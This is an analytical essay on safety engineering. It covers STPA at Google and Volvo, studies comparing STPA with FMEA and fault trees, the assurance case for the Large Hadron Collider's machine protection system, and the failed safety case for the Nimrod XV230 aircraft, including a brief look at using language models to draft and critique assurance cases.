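Google began teaching STPA in 2021 with a class of 40. Holthaus, who develops the training, explains that the early examples, such as the Mars Polar Lander crash, came from physical systems, and many employees could not see how they applied to software. The instructors then tried a two-day workshop on control structures alone. Each of the seven participants brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice.

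Choosing the right level of abstraction was especially hard to teach. If participants draw every component, the diagram is as unmanageable as the data-flow diagram it was supposed to replace, but if they draw the whole service as one box, nobody will see the missing feedback inside it. Holthaus says that people need time, practice and expert help to learn how much detail to include.

A later three-day workshop covered the whole method. It filled up within days, but only about half the people who had registered came. Those who came enjoyed it, but most did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google has since added 30- and 60-minute tutorials and started work on a recorded course in which participants begin analysing their own system as homework. Google still plans to have an STPA expert join them later. The engineer-weeks that Falzone and Treynor Sloss report are probably for analyses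 done with such an expert, so a team that starts alone would probably take longer or find less.

Google has also shortened the method. On the podcast, Theo Klein says his colleagues usually do about 20% of an STPA and rarely have time to finish one, because they find so much in the first part. They covered roughly that share of the control structure for the road closures. Snover contrasts this with the approach taught at MIT and also used for nuclear plants, which requires a solution to every problem. Google's engineers instead choose what to fix based on how many ways a scenario could happen and what it would cost to prevent.

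Stopping at 20% is a sensible way to improve a design quickly, but it gives up much of what makes STPA systematic. If the flaws in the road-closure design were spread evenly, seven in the first 20% would suggest another 28 in the rest. There were probably fewer, since the engineers had good reason to start with the most worrying part, but nobody knows. That risk may be acceptable for a map, but analysts who stopped at 20% could hardly claim in an aircraft's safety case that they had found all the hazards.

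### Comparisons with older methods

Researchers have compared STPA directly with fault trees and FMEA, though mostly on small systems. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups of seven and gave them three systems to analyse: a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used a different method for each system, with two hours per task, and wrote a list of safety requirements for the software.

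| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |

The differences between the shares were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the shares "recall", but they calculated them from everything the students wrote down with any of the three methods, which is why the shares add up to 100%. Recall usually means the proportion of real problems that a method finds, and they did not check the lists against a set of known hazards. STPA also took longer, so per minute the students produced only about 10% more requirements with it than with FMEA. The 21 students worked in groups, which produced only three reports for each method.

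In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) compared the hazards that each method found in a car's forward collision avoidance system. One researcher used STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, who had not seen those results, used FMEA and found 21. According to the detailed list, 11 of the STPA hazards had no match in the FMEA results, and eight of the FMEA hazards had no match in the STPA results. (The summary gives nine instead of 11, apparently because two STPA hazards each matched two from FMEA.) Both methods found similar types of hazard, including software errors, which supporters of STPA often say older methods miss. STPA gave more detailed causes, while FMEA ranked the risks.

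The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. FMEA found half of the hazards on the STPA list. If it found half of all the hazards that exist, its 19 distinct hazards imply a total of about 38. The two lists together contain 30, which leaves about eight that neither researcher found. This assumes that a hazard missed by one method is no more likely to be missed by the other. Some hazards are hard to spot with any method, so the true number could well be higher. With one analyst per method, it is also impossible to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst.

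Two studies measured accuracy against a reference list. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods on an imaginary workplace, again with one analyst per method. STPA found the largest share of the listed risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, STPA identified the most risks, but its accuracy and the stability of its results were only weak to moderate. The other two methods in that study, which also analyse whole systems, were not statistically significantly better or worse. Some of Google's hundreds of scenarios may therefore be incorrect predictions.

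Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to the aircraft braking system that the aviation guideline ARP 4761 uses as its worked example, and found hazards that the guideline's analysis had left out. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, one safety specialist agreed that the field needed better methods than the traditional ones but was wary of generalizing from a single textbook example.

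On balance, STPA seems to produce more material than the older methods, particularly about causes and interactions, and to take more time. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* reviews comparisons of the methods, several of which recommend using STPA together with another method. This looks like the best advice for anyone who has time for both, since each method in the car study found hazards that the other missed.

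### Eight driverless trucks in a quarry

Volvo's construction equipment division tried STPA on a different kind of large system, in which many machines work together. In its Electric Site project, eight driverless trucks carried crushed rock through a quarry, where people drove an excavator and a loader. A central server directed the trucks, and a person could take over any of them by remote control.

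Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat analysed this handover for one truck in *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*. They started with two losses, harm to people and damage to equipment, and four hazards, such as a truck entering a dangerous area. In a first brainstorming session on a simplified control structure, they identified 15 unsafe control actions. In one, the server releases a truck for remote control without a request, so the truck could keep moving with nobody in charge.

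The team then simulated the same handover with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark the current state of each machine and move when something happens. In the simulation, the truck ended up under automatic and remote control at once. A real truck can't be in both states, but this result led the researchers to a real danger. If the operator hands a truck back to the server by mistake and immediately asks for it again, slow messages may leave the server and the truck with different records of who is in control. A mixture of old and new orders could then put the truck in the wrong state, even though each message is reasonable by itself. The STPA had not revealed this problem.

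When analysts write causal scenarios in STPA, they can consider more than one command, as well as out-of-date information. Thomas and colleagues, for example, include a scenario in which two rollbacks conflict. Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, therefore overstate the method's limits when they conclude that it cannot find scenarios that involve combinations of commands, chains of failures or changes of state, because analysts examine one command at a time. But STPA has no step that works through all such combinations and relies on analysts to think of them, whereas a simulation can try thousands.

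Simulation is also difficult to scale. If the server's record, the truck and the remote control each have two states, one truck has eight possible combinations of states, and eight trucks have nearly 17 million. Baumgart and colleagues modelled only one truck and warn that the diagrams can become very complex as the number of machines grows.

The project's final report, *SUCCESS* (University of York, 2020), lists other hazards, which involve shared resources or machines that come too close together. Analysts could not derive these from the control structure because the diagram contains no information about either. The team found more hazards by using other hazard analysis methods and a detailed simulation of the site.

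Changes to the site were an even bigger difficulty, because routes, machines and tasks in a quarry can change from one day to the next. After each change, analysts would have to revisit the whole control structure and look for unsafe commands again, which would take "huge efforts" according to the report. Google's services also change constantly, but Falzone and Treynor Sloss only describe how much work an analysis takes, not how much it takes to keep one up to date.

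## An assurance case for the Large Hadron Collider

The results of a hazard analysis often go into a safety case, an argument that a system is safe. Engineers use the broader term "assurance case" for any argument of this form, including one about security or reliability. Companies usually keep their cases confidential, so most published examples are small and written to illustrate a method.

One of the few large public assurance cases is for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues) describes how engineers at Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety consultancy, wrote the case with university researchers. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the case's cost and findings.

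### Claims, evidence and doubts

As in the level crossing example, an assurance case supports its top claim with smaller claims and evidence, and explains why they are enough. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, call Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) the most widely used way to draw all this. A GSN diagram for the level crossing might include these elements:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
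| Goal (a claim) | The crossing is acceptably safe for road traffic and trains |
| Context | The line has two tracks and a speed limit of 160 km/h |
| Strategy (how the argument proceeds) | Consider each hazard in turn |
| Smaller goal | The gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing |
| Assumption | No train exceeds the speed limit |
| Solution (evidence) | The model checker's output |

People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they can easily collect evidence that it is safe and overlook reasons to doubt it. Eliminative argumentation, the notation that the collider team used, includes these doubts in the diagram. Engineers call each doubt a defeater and often begin it with "unless". A defeater can challenge a claim (the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing, unless ice has jammed it), a piece of evidence (the model checker approved the controller,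 unless someone has changed the controller since) or a step in the reasoning (controlling every listed hazard makes the crossing safe, unless the list is incomplete).

Engineers answer a defeater with further claims and evidence. If they can't, it stays in the diagram as a residual doubt, so the person who approves the system can see it and decide whether to accept the risk. Newer versions of GSN also allow defeaters.

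### From the top claim to a block of graphite

The LHC sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring, and thousands of magnets keep them on course. Wenninger (2016), in *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC*, gives a record of 140 megajoules stored in one beam, about the energy of 33 kilograms of TNT. A beam that strays from its path can damage the collider. The machine protection system has to notice this and steer the whole beam into a large graphite block within 400 microseconds (millionths of a second):

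| Step | Longest time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Monitors around the ring detect stray particles and alert the interlock | 80 |
| The interlock passes the order on to the dump system | 120 |
| The dump system waits for a gap in the beam, so that its magnets can switch on safely | 89 |
| The whole beam leaves the ring | 89 |
| Total | 378 |

The top claim of the case is that this system protects the collider against damage from stray beams. The team split the claim into four, one each for the monitors, the interlock, the dump system and a unit that supplies settings such as the beam's energy. One line of argument about the dump system runs as follows, with some intermediate levels left out:

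| Type of node | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The protection system protects the collider against damage from stray beams |
| Claim | The graphite block will safely absorb the beams |
| Defeater | Unless a highly concentrated beam heats the block beyond its safe temperature |
| Strategy | Consider how much heat the block can take and how it cools |
| Inference rule | If the block can take the heat of one beam and cools after each dump, it will never get too hot |
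| Claim | The block has time to cool after each dump |
| Evidence | A procedure that never lets a new run start while the block may be too hot |

The evidence counters the defeater only if the procedure works. A sceptic could add another defeater underneath, such as "unless the temperature reading is wrong", and someone would then have to find evidence about the sensor.

The diagram doesn't answer another doubt about the dump system, which concerns a sudden loss of power. The team marked this doubt as undeveloped after CERN's experts had reviewed the case. CERN may well have an answer in documents that the team did not have, so the gap doesn't mean that a power cut would wreck the collider.

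### Three months of work

The case covers only damage from stray beams. It leaves out quenches, in which a magnet suddenly stops being superconducting, although the protection system has to deal with these too and the energy stored in the magnet circuits could also do serious damage.

Three engineers from the consultancy and one doctoral student wrote the case from public documents, mainly eight papers and four technical reports. They spent two weeks reading, about seven weeks writing and two weeks on internal review. Millet and colleagues count 509 nodes (boxes in the diagram). Viger and colleagues count 506, including 146 claims, 105 defeaters and 70 pieces of evidence. The work took 92 working days, and the team made 2,543 additions, edits and deletions, about five for every node in the final version.

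Viger and colleagues call this effort negligible compared with the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly $200 million spent on its protection system. Almost any document would take negligible effort by that comparison. A more useful comparison would be with what experienced reviewers could have found in the same 92 days without drawing a diagram, but nobody tried this. The 92 days also exclude CERN staff time. According to Millet and colleagues, the four authors started with no knowledge of the protection system. But the consultancy had audited parts of it from 2009, and Viger and colleagues say this earlier work helped.

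The team had trouble keeping the text consistent. They used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same thing, and reviewers could not tell whether the differences were deliberate, so the team had to agree on a vocabulary and rewrite the case. Another main challenge was matching the argument to details in the documents. A change to one node could also require the same change in similar parts of the diagram, and the software had no good way to find those parts.

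### What CERN's engineers made of it

Three senior CERN experts reviewed and edited the case and checked how the team had classified the 105 defeaters. They moved 27 to a different category, usually because they could point to better answers than the team had found. They also turned three claims into defeaters and added one new defeater. After the review, 94 of the original 105 defeaters were classed as at least partly addressed in the public documents, one as irrelevant, and ten as relevant but not detailed in the documents.

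From these results, Viger and colleagues calculate a precision of 1, because every doubt the team had considered relevant was relevant, and a recall of 0.94, because the team identified 102 of 108 relevant doubts. The recall figure is weak evidence of completeness, because the 108 are only the doubts that the team or the reviewers thought of, and people reading a finished argument may well overlook the same things as its authors. The reviewers weren't independent either, since the three CERN experts whom Millet and colleagues thank for their review are co-authors of the evaluation. The consultancy also develops Socrates, the software in which the team wrote the case.

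Millet and colleagues say that ten of the defeaters "expose unmitigated risks", but these may reflect gaps in the public documents rather than in the machine. Joyce, Millet and colleagues (2023) report in *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument* that the work found gaps in the public documentation but revealed no previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Rees, Casey and colleagues (2023) report in *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation* that CERN's experts agreed the case described their system accurately. The experts were particularly interested in the dependencies it showed between subsystems. For example, the dump system has absorbers that protect the collider if a dump goes wrong. They can take the heat of a beam with normal particle density, but the dump system does not control the density. The authors recorded this as a defeater and found the answer in the branch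 about the monitors, which check the density. They found six such links between branches, all underneath defeaters, by reviewing each other's work in regular meetings.

The team also used the case to derive 19 performance indicators, such as the number of unreported detector failures. CERN's system for analysing each run already covered most of them. This overlap shows that the indicators were sensible, but also that CERN could identify most of them without an assurance case.

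### When a decision depends on the case

No decision depended on the collider case. CERN's staff had trusted the protection system for nearly 15 years, and the authors wanted to record why before the original developers retired or moved on. When a company writes a case during design, a regulator may use it to decide whether the system can operate, and the company has to work with unfinished designs and missing test results. Viger and colleagues expect precision and recall to be lower in these conditions.

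An assurance case written early can be more useful, because a new doubt can still change the design before changes become expensive. But the incentives are worse, because a manufacturer that records a doubt it can't resolve may delay its own product, whereas the collider team lost nothing by doing so. Writing the case after a system has entered service does not remove the pressure to leave out such doubts, as the failed safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft showed.

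*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) provides some evidence that defeaters help with live products. One interviewee worked for a company that had written a safety case for every release of its product. When the company first looked for defeaters, it found about 25 problems that the earlier cases had missed, and around 12 were not easy to fix. This is one person's recollection of one unnamed product, but it suggests that looking for defeaters can reveal problems that a company's own engineers had not noticed, which the collider study could not show.

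### What gets harder as the argument grows

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports on 45- to 60-minute interviews with nine people who had six to 25 years of experience, including developers, safety analysts, researchers and two assessors from a US federal agency. The researchers grouped the difficulties that came up into seven types and asked the participants to rate each one. Scalability, meaning the difficulty of navigating and understanding a large case, ranked first, and managing change ranked second.

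The collider case has about 100 branches and goes at least 12 levels deep. If 20 boxes fit legibly on a page, the case fills 26 pages. A reader checking the claim about the absorbers has to jump to another branch. The team relied more and more on software that could search the diagram and collapse parts of it. One safety analyst in Cheng and colleagues' study used GSN diagrams sparingly and put the rest of the argument into text and tables.

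Changing one part of a case can affect parts that seem unrelated. If an upgrade made the collider's interlock 30 microseconds slower, an engineer would probably remember to update the claim about the interlock's speed. But the longest total time would also rise from 378 to 408 microseconds, so the top claim would no longer hold, even though every claim about the monitors and the dump system stayed true. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, notes that some cases have thousands of connected nodes and that finding everything a change affects can be expensive and error-prone. Wei and colleagues report that engineers still do this mostly by hand. Most participants in the automotive study *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* also named tracing links and analysing changes as main challenges.

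It is also hard to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from their professional networks, who averaged 16 years of work in assurance. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Some valued defeaters but did not know when to stop looking for more.

Only two respondents had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods. These methods assign numbers to the evidence and combine them, level by level up the tree, to calculate a figure for the top claim. For a case with 500 nodes, one method needs 1,000 numbers, two for every node, and another needs between 1,500 and 2,000. Somebody has to choose all these numbers and defend them to a regulator. Diemert and colleagues recount that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce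 the published examples of several methods but mostly failed or got implausible results.

A simpler measure is the number of defeaters resolved, but authors can easily inflate it. If they have resolved 90 out of 100, they can add 100 trivial doubts, resolve them all and report 190 out of 200.

### Modules and patterns

One proposed remedy is to divide a case into modules, so that each team can maintain or reuse the argument for its own component. If a claim depends on a claim established in another module, the author adds an "away goal" that refers to it. A contract then records how the modules fit together. In the collider case, the argument about the absorbers would use an away goal to refer to a claim in the module for the monitors.

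Modules make known links easier to follow, but someone still has to notice the links first, as the collider team did in its meetings. Wei and colleagues also built software that connects an assurance case to design models and other engineering documents, and identifies which claims a change affects. They demonstrated it on an autonomous underwater vehicle. The demonstration is evidence that the approach can work, but it doesn't show how much effort the software would save on a case with thousands of nodes and many authors.

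Patterns are ready-made argument structures with blanks to fill in. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes common doubts, called defeaters, in its patterns, so people writing a safety case don't have to think of them all themselves. It leaves open how to manage the case and its defeaters as the system changes. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants had benefited from patterns. The collider team used no patterns, and fewer suitable ones were available for a one-of-a-kind machine than for, say, a car.

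Patterns also make it easier to write a plausible case without understanding the system. Joyce and colleagues give a similar warning about arguments that a company followed the right standards, which people can write with "little or no understanding of the technical design". The claim that the graphite block has time to cool is harder to write without understanding the machine.

### Letting software write the argument, or attack it

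*I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) suggests that automation could speed up the writing of safety cases, but calls the lack of tools a significant limitation. Language models are one way to fill this gap. In one test that Viger and colleagues summarise, a model had "moderate" success at reproducing three fragments of real cases. The main danger is that a model will invent support for a claim. In an example by Viger, an engineer asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night, and the model answers that it is, citing infrared sensors that the car doesn't have.

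Viger therefore recommends using models to look for defeaters. An invented doubt wastes an engineer's time, but it does not make an unsafe system look safe. Reviewers assessed 171 machine-generated defeaters, and eight practitioners tried the method while working on assurance cases:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Generated defeaters that practitioners added to their cases | About 32% |
| Generated defeaters that gave concrete details of what was wrong, where and why | About 52% |
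| Generated defeaters with errors that nobody could repair | About 5% |
| Defeaters in the user study that only people found | About 23% |
| Defeaters in the user study that only the model found | About 30% |

These are good results for a second opinion that takes little effort to get, and current models would probably do better. They do not show whether any of the adopted doubts led to a safer system. Viger has also tried using models to find which parts of a case a change affects. Early tests succeeded on narrow tasks, such as replacing one argument pattern with another throughout a case, but such tasks are much easier than noticing that a slower interlock uses up the time available for the dump.

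Finding more doubts also creates more records to maintain. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that engineers document defeaters inconsistently. It proposes a standard card for each defeater that records who raised it, why it matters, which version of the system it applies to and when to review it. The cards could help an engineer who inherits a case from someone who has left. So far, Gohar and colleagues have tried them in two case studies but not with a group of users. Filling in 105 cards for the collider would also add a lot of writing.

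### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes making the argument itself stricter. In many assurance cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. Under Assurance 2.0, they should guarantee it wherever possible. The crossing case would need an added claim that the list of hazards is complete, with evidence for it. This makes the case harder to write, but a reviewer can see the weak point at once.

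The method also asks whether evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. If *c* is the claim and *e* the evidence, one measure of this is:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

Here P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose that a sound crossing controller passes a test 99% of the time and a faulty one passes 11% of the time. A pass then has a weight of 0.88 / 1.10 = 0.8. If the faulty controller would also pass 99% of the time, the weight is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend calculating the weight in most cases, because asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false is enough to expose much weak evidence.

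Authors must also search for defeaters and either resolve each one or consciously accept it. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) say this is necessary because human judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias.

The method can give an overall figure by adding up the doubts about all the pieces of evidence that a claim needs. If five pieces are each 99% certain, the total doubt is at most 5%. With 70 such pieces, as many as in the collider case, the total could be as high as 70%, leaving a guarantee of only 30% confidence in the top claim. A guarantee of 95% confidence would require each piece to be about 99.93% certain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this way of combining doubts relatively pessimistic and suggests it for small arguments in which confidence is already high. It is therefore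 least useful for the large cases that are hardest to judge by reading.

The evidence for Assurance 2.0 is mainly that software can support it. A program called Clarissa helps authors build such cases and adds up the doubts in them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how to check the logic of these cases automatically. Such a check could find a missing step in the argument about the graphite block but could not establish whether the block has time to cool.

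## The Nimrod safety case and the loss of aircraft XV230

Unlike the collider case, the safety case for Britain's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft was a working document that the Ministry of Defence (MoD) used to manage the aircraft's risks. On 2 September 2006, about a year after the case was complete, the Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes how the crew sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar. About six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

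Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister specialising in aviation, spent two years investigating the loss at the government's request. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examines the safety case in unusual detail.

### A hot pipe and three design changes

XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter service, in October 1969, and was nearly 37 years old when it exploded. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Review's executive summary, which blames flaws that designers introduced at three different times:

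| Date | Change | Part in the fire |
|---|---|---|
| About 1969 | Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air between engines | Ran close to fuel pipes |
| About 1979 | British Aerospace added a cooling pack connected to the duct | Included the most probable point of ignition |
| About 1989 | British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air | Allowed the overflow that was the most likely source of fuel |

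The duct let the crew shut down an engine in flight and restart it with hot air from another. According to the engineering society SPE, the duct passed through the bottom of a bay where fuel could pool, among tightly packed pipes with many couplings that could leak. It could reach 400 degrees. Fuel probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in the bay and touched an exposed part of the duct.

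Enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators relied on photographs and recovered recordings. The Review concludes that the duct undoubtedly ignited the fuel, but it does not rule out a leaking coupling as the source of that fuel.

Each change had a sensible purpose, but the combination was dangerous. An engineer who assessed the refuelling equipment in 1989 by considering only tanks, valves and pumps could easily have overlooked a duct that another company had installed 20 years earlier.

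### How the fire hazard got through

Work on the Nimrod safety case began in 2001, and from September 2002 regulations required one for every military aircraft. The Nimrod case took four years and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the MoD's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

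The analysts did identify the danger of fire from the duct. It was hazard H73 on their list, and the Review's summary shows what happened to it:

| Organisation | What it did |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Left H73 "Open" and "Unclassified", without a proper assessment |
| BAE Systems, at handover meetings in 2004 | Gave the impression that the whole task was complete |
| QinetiQ | Signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports |
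| MoD project team | Signed off BAE's work, then classed H73 as "Tolerable" |

H73 was one of many unfinished entries. BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and H73 was both. For many of these hazards, BAE had written little more than a vague recommendation for further work. The Review found that the company deliberately hid from its customer how much work was unfinished.

Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that the chance of an explosion in the bay had been graded "improbable", according to Army Technology. The hazards were categorised at a meeting in August 2004, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Baber also said that the team would not have passed the aircraft as safe to fly if it had known what was learned later.

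In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case was still unfinished, so there was time to reassess hazard H73. The Nimrod Review calls the incident a missed "wake up call".

The Review concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. The hazard was already on the list and marked as unfinished, so nobody needed unusual foresight to ask for the work to be done, although investigators who know which bay caught fire can easily overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand. It is less certain that finishing the assessment would have led to a redesign, because an analyst who thought the fire improbable might still have accepted the risk.

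### How much was due to scale

Some of the causes came from the size and age of the system. To find a danger created by three changes over 20 years, analysts can use zonal hazard analysis, in which they examine the aircraft one compartment at a time and ask what could leak, overheat or break there, and what that would affect. *AAPWG Paper 011*, later guidance from the UK government, says that an aircraft whose use has changed, or which has been in service for some time, will probably need a zonal hazard analysis of the whole aircraft. This method would have suited the Nimrod better than STPA alone, which would not have shown that a fuel pipe was next to a hot duct, just as it did not show Volvo's trucks getting too close together.

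Age also made the documents less reliable. Haddon-Cave calls many safety cases for old equipment "archaeological" because they reconstruct decades-old design work. They do not show the condition of a seal after 30 years. The ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, could have supplied some of this knowledge. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) says that none of them took part and very few knew the case existed. A review at Kinloss like the one CERN's engineers gave the collider case would have cost little compared with the £400,000 already spent.

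With three organisations involved, each could assume that another had checked the work. The MoD was reorganising its support for aircraft, and the part responsible for that support aimed to cut its costs by 20% in five years. One former senior officer told the Review that by 2004, getting ahead meant being "on top of your budget". Delays to a replacement aircraft kept the fleet in service, and without them XV230 would probably have been retired before September 2006.

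Other causes had little to do with scale. BAE rushed the work and cut corners. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision, did not read BAE's reports carefully and did not follow its own safety plan. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. According to the Review, many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

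That flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed. A fleet that has flown 300,000 hours without a catastrophic fire could still, at 95% confidence, have a rate of one such fire every 100,000 hours. At 10,000 flying hours a year, that would mean losing an aircraft about once a decade. Flights before 1989 also provided little evidence about fires caused by the permanent refuelling equipment. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which people had become used to. Haddon-Cave calls this the "normalization of deviance".

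Zonal analysis might have found the danger years earlier, and software could have prevented the case from being marked as complete while hazards were still open. But the project team dealt with H73 by calling it "Tolerable", which such software would have allowed. Adding a defeater such as "unless fuel reaches the duct" would only have repeated what was already recorded in H73. Scale helps explain why the danger lasted for decades, but conduct seems to be the main reason the safety case failed to remove it.

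### Shorter cases with more input from operators

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Many were long and repetitive, partly to justify the consultants' invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Some consultants had never seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but not whether the argument was right. He had also seen diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and warned against taking comfort from their complexity.

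Few of these criticisms were new. In 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began, Lord Cullen had reported after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that railway safety cases tended to be bureaucratic, that operators relied too much on outside experts to write them, and that audits followed paper trails.

Tim Kelly of the University of York had described several ways in which safety cases go wrong. In one, a diagram contains the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to a hazard log, where the real position is less simple. Anyone who counted the open entries in the Nimrod's hazard log could have seen that such a claim was false.

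Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them, but to rename them "Risk Cases" so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He recommended that they be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Each type of aircraft would have one concise case for its whole life, backed by a single risk register. The regulator and the armed services would maintain it themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft.

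The last recommendation addresses a clear gap. It is less clear that bringing the work in-house would have saved XV230. Haddon-Cave described the Nimrod case as "entirely outsourced" in a 2017 speech, but his Review attributes the third phase to the MoD's project team, which classed H73 as tolerable.

A safety case can also be too short. The collider case needed about 500 boxes to cover one kind of damage, and a two-page summary of it would hide most of the doubts. Cullen proposed that the safety case describe the methods used and refer readers to the details. This makes the main document readable, but someone still has to check the details, and nobody at QinetiQ did.

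### What changed afterwards

Haddon-Cave reports that the government accepted almost all of the 84 recommendations, and in April 2010 it established the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying. The Independent reported that the RAF moved two officers to posts with no safety duties.

Official guidance also changed. The UK government's military manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has sections on keeping a case up to date throughout an aircraft's life and on how a safety case differs from the report that summarises it. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors an appendix on the faults the Review found. The name "Risk Case" seems not to have lasted, since the manual still refers to safety cases.

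It is harder to tell whether practice improved. In 2016, a routine inspection found wiring problems in the RAF's six Sentry aircraft, and the fleet stopped flying. Aerossurance cites later reports that some wires were arcing under the floor and that the fire blankets were not fireproof. At a seminar in 2017, speakers discussed poor standards of wiring maintenance. Aerossurance says this raises doubts about progress since 2006, although it also praises a new manager and advisers for the action they had taken.

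The Sentry case supports both views, because another old aircraft had developed a fire risk, but this time an inspection found it and the RAF acted before anyone died. One incident can't show whether the typical military safety case is now better than the Nimrod's, and new guidance is weak evidence of improvement because the Nimrod team ignored the guidance it already had.

### Disputes over dates and blame

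The Review emphasises a period of cuts and reorganisation that began with a defence review in 1998. In *XV230 Chapter 13*, which covers this period, Haddon-Cave writes that "Safety and airworthiness slipped off the top of the agenda." He also singles out ten people for significant criticism: three at BAE, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two former heads of the MoD's logistics organisation.

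Critics say Haddon-Cave chose the wrong date and therefore blamed the wrong people. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a page on a campaigning website, traces the failures to an RAF supply policy that took effect in January 1988. It accuses him of disregarding audits and reports showing that this policy ran down the airworthiness system throughout the 1990s. It also defends Baber. Under the regulations, he should have inherited a Nimrod safety case that his predecessors had kept up to date. There was none, so the critics say he did more than his predecessors by commissioning one.

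Another page on the site, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, compares two sets of cuts. The Review criticised General Sir Sam Cowan, the first of the two logistics chiefs, for savings of 20%, which the critics say had little or no effect on airworthiness. It praised Air Chief Marshal Michael Alcock, the RAF's chief engineer from 1991 to 1996, although the critics say there were three consecutive cuts of 28% to the direct airworthiness budget from 1991. If each cut applied to the remaining budget, the three together would have removed 63% of the original.

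The website presents only one side, but the Review contains some support for its dating of the decline in resources. A 1998 report on the Nimrod warned of a conflict between "ever-reducing resources" and increasing demands, so resources must already have been falling for some time by then. An earlier decline would make it fairer to spread responsibility more widely, and might explain why the MoD had too few people able to challenge BAE's work, but it would not excuse anyone for signing off reports without reading them.

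Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, notes that the Review had no statutory powers, worked from MoD premises and borrowed some MoD staff. He still considers its independence beyond doubt because it criticised people by name. Naming them shows that Haddon-Cave was willing to criticise the MoD, but not whether he criticised the right people there.

### Whether Nimrod was exceptional

A single accident inquiry can't show how common such failures are. In *Understanding safety engineering practice*, Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) propose investigating this by comparing what an organisation wants safety work to achieve (practice as desired), what its written standards require (practice as required), and what observers see its engineers do (practice as observed).

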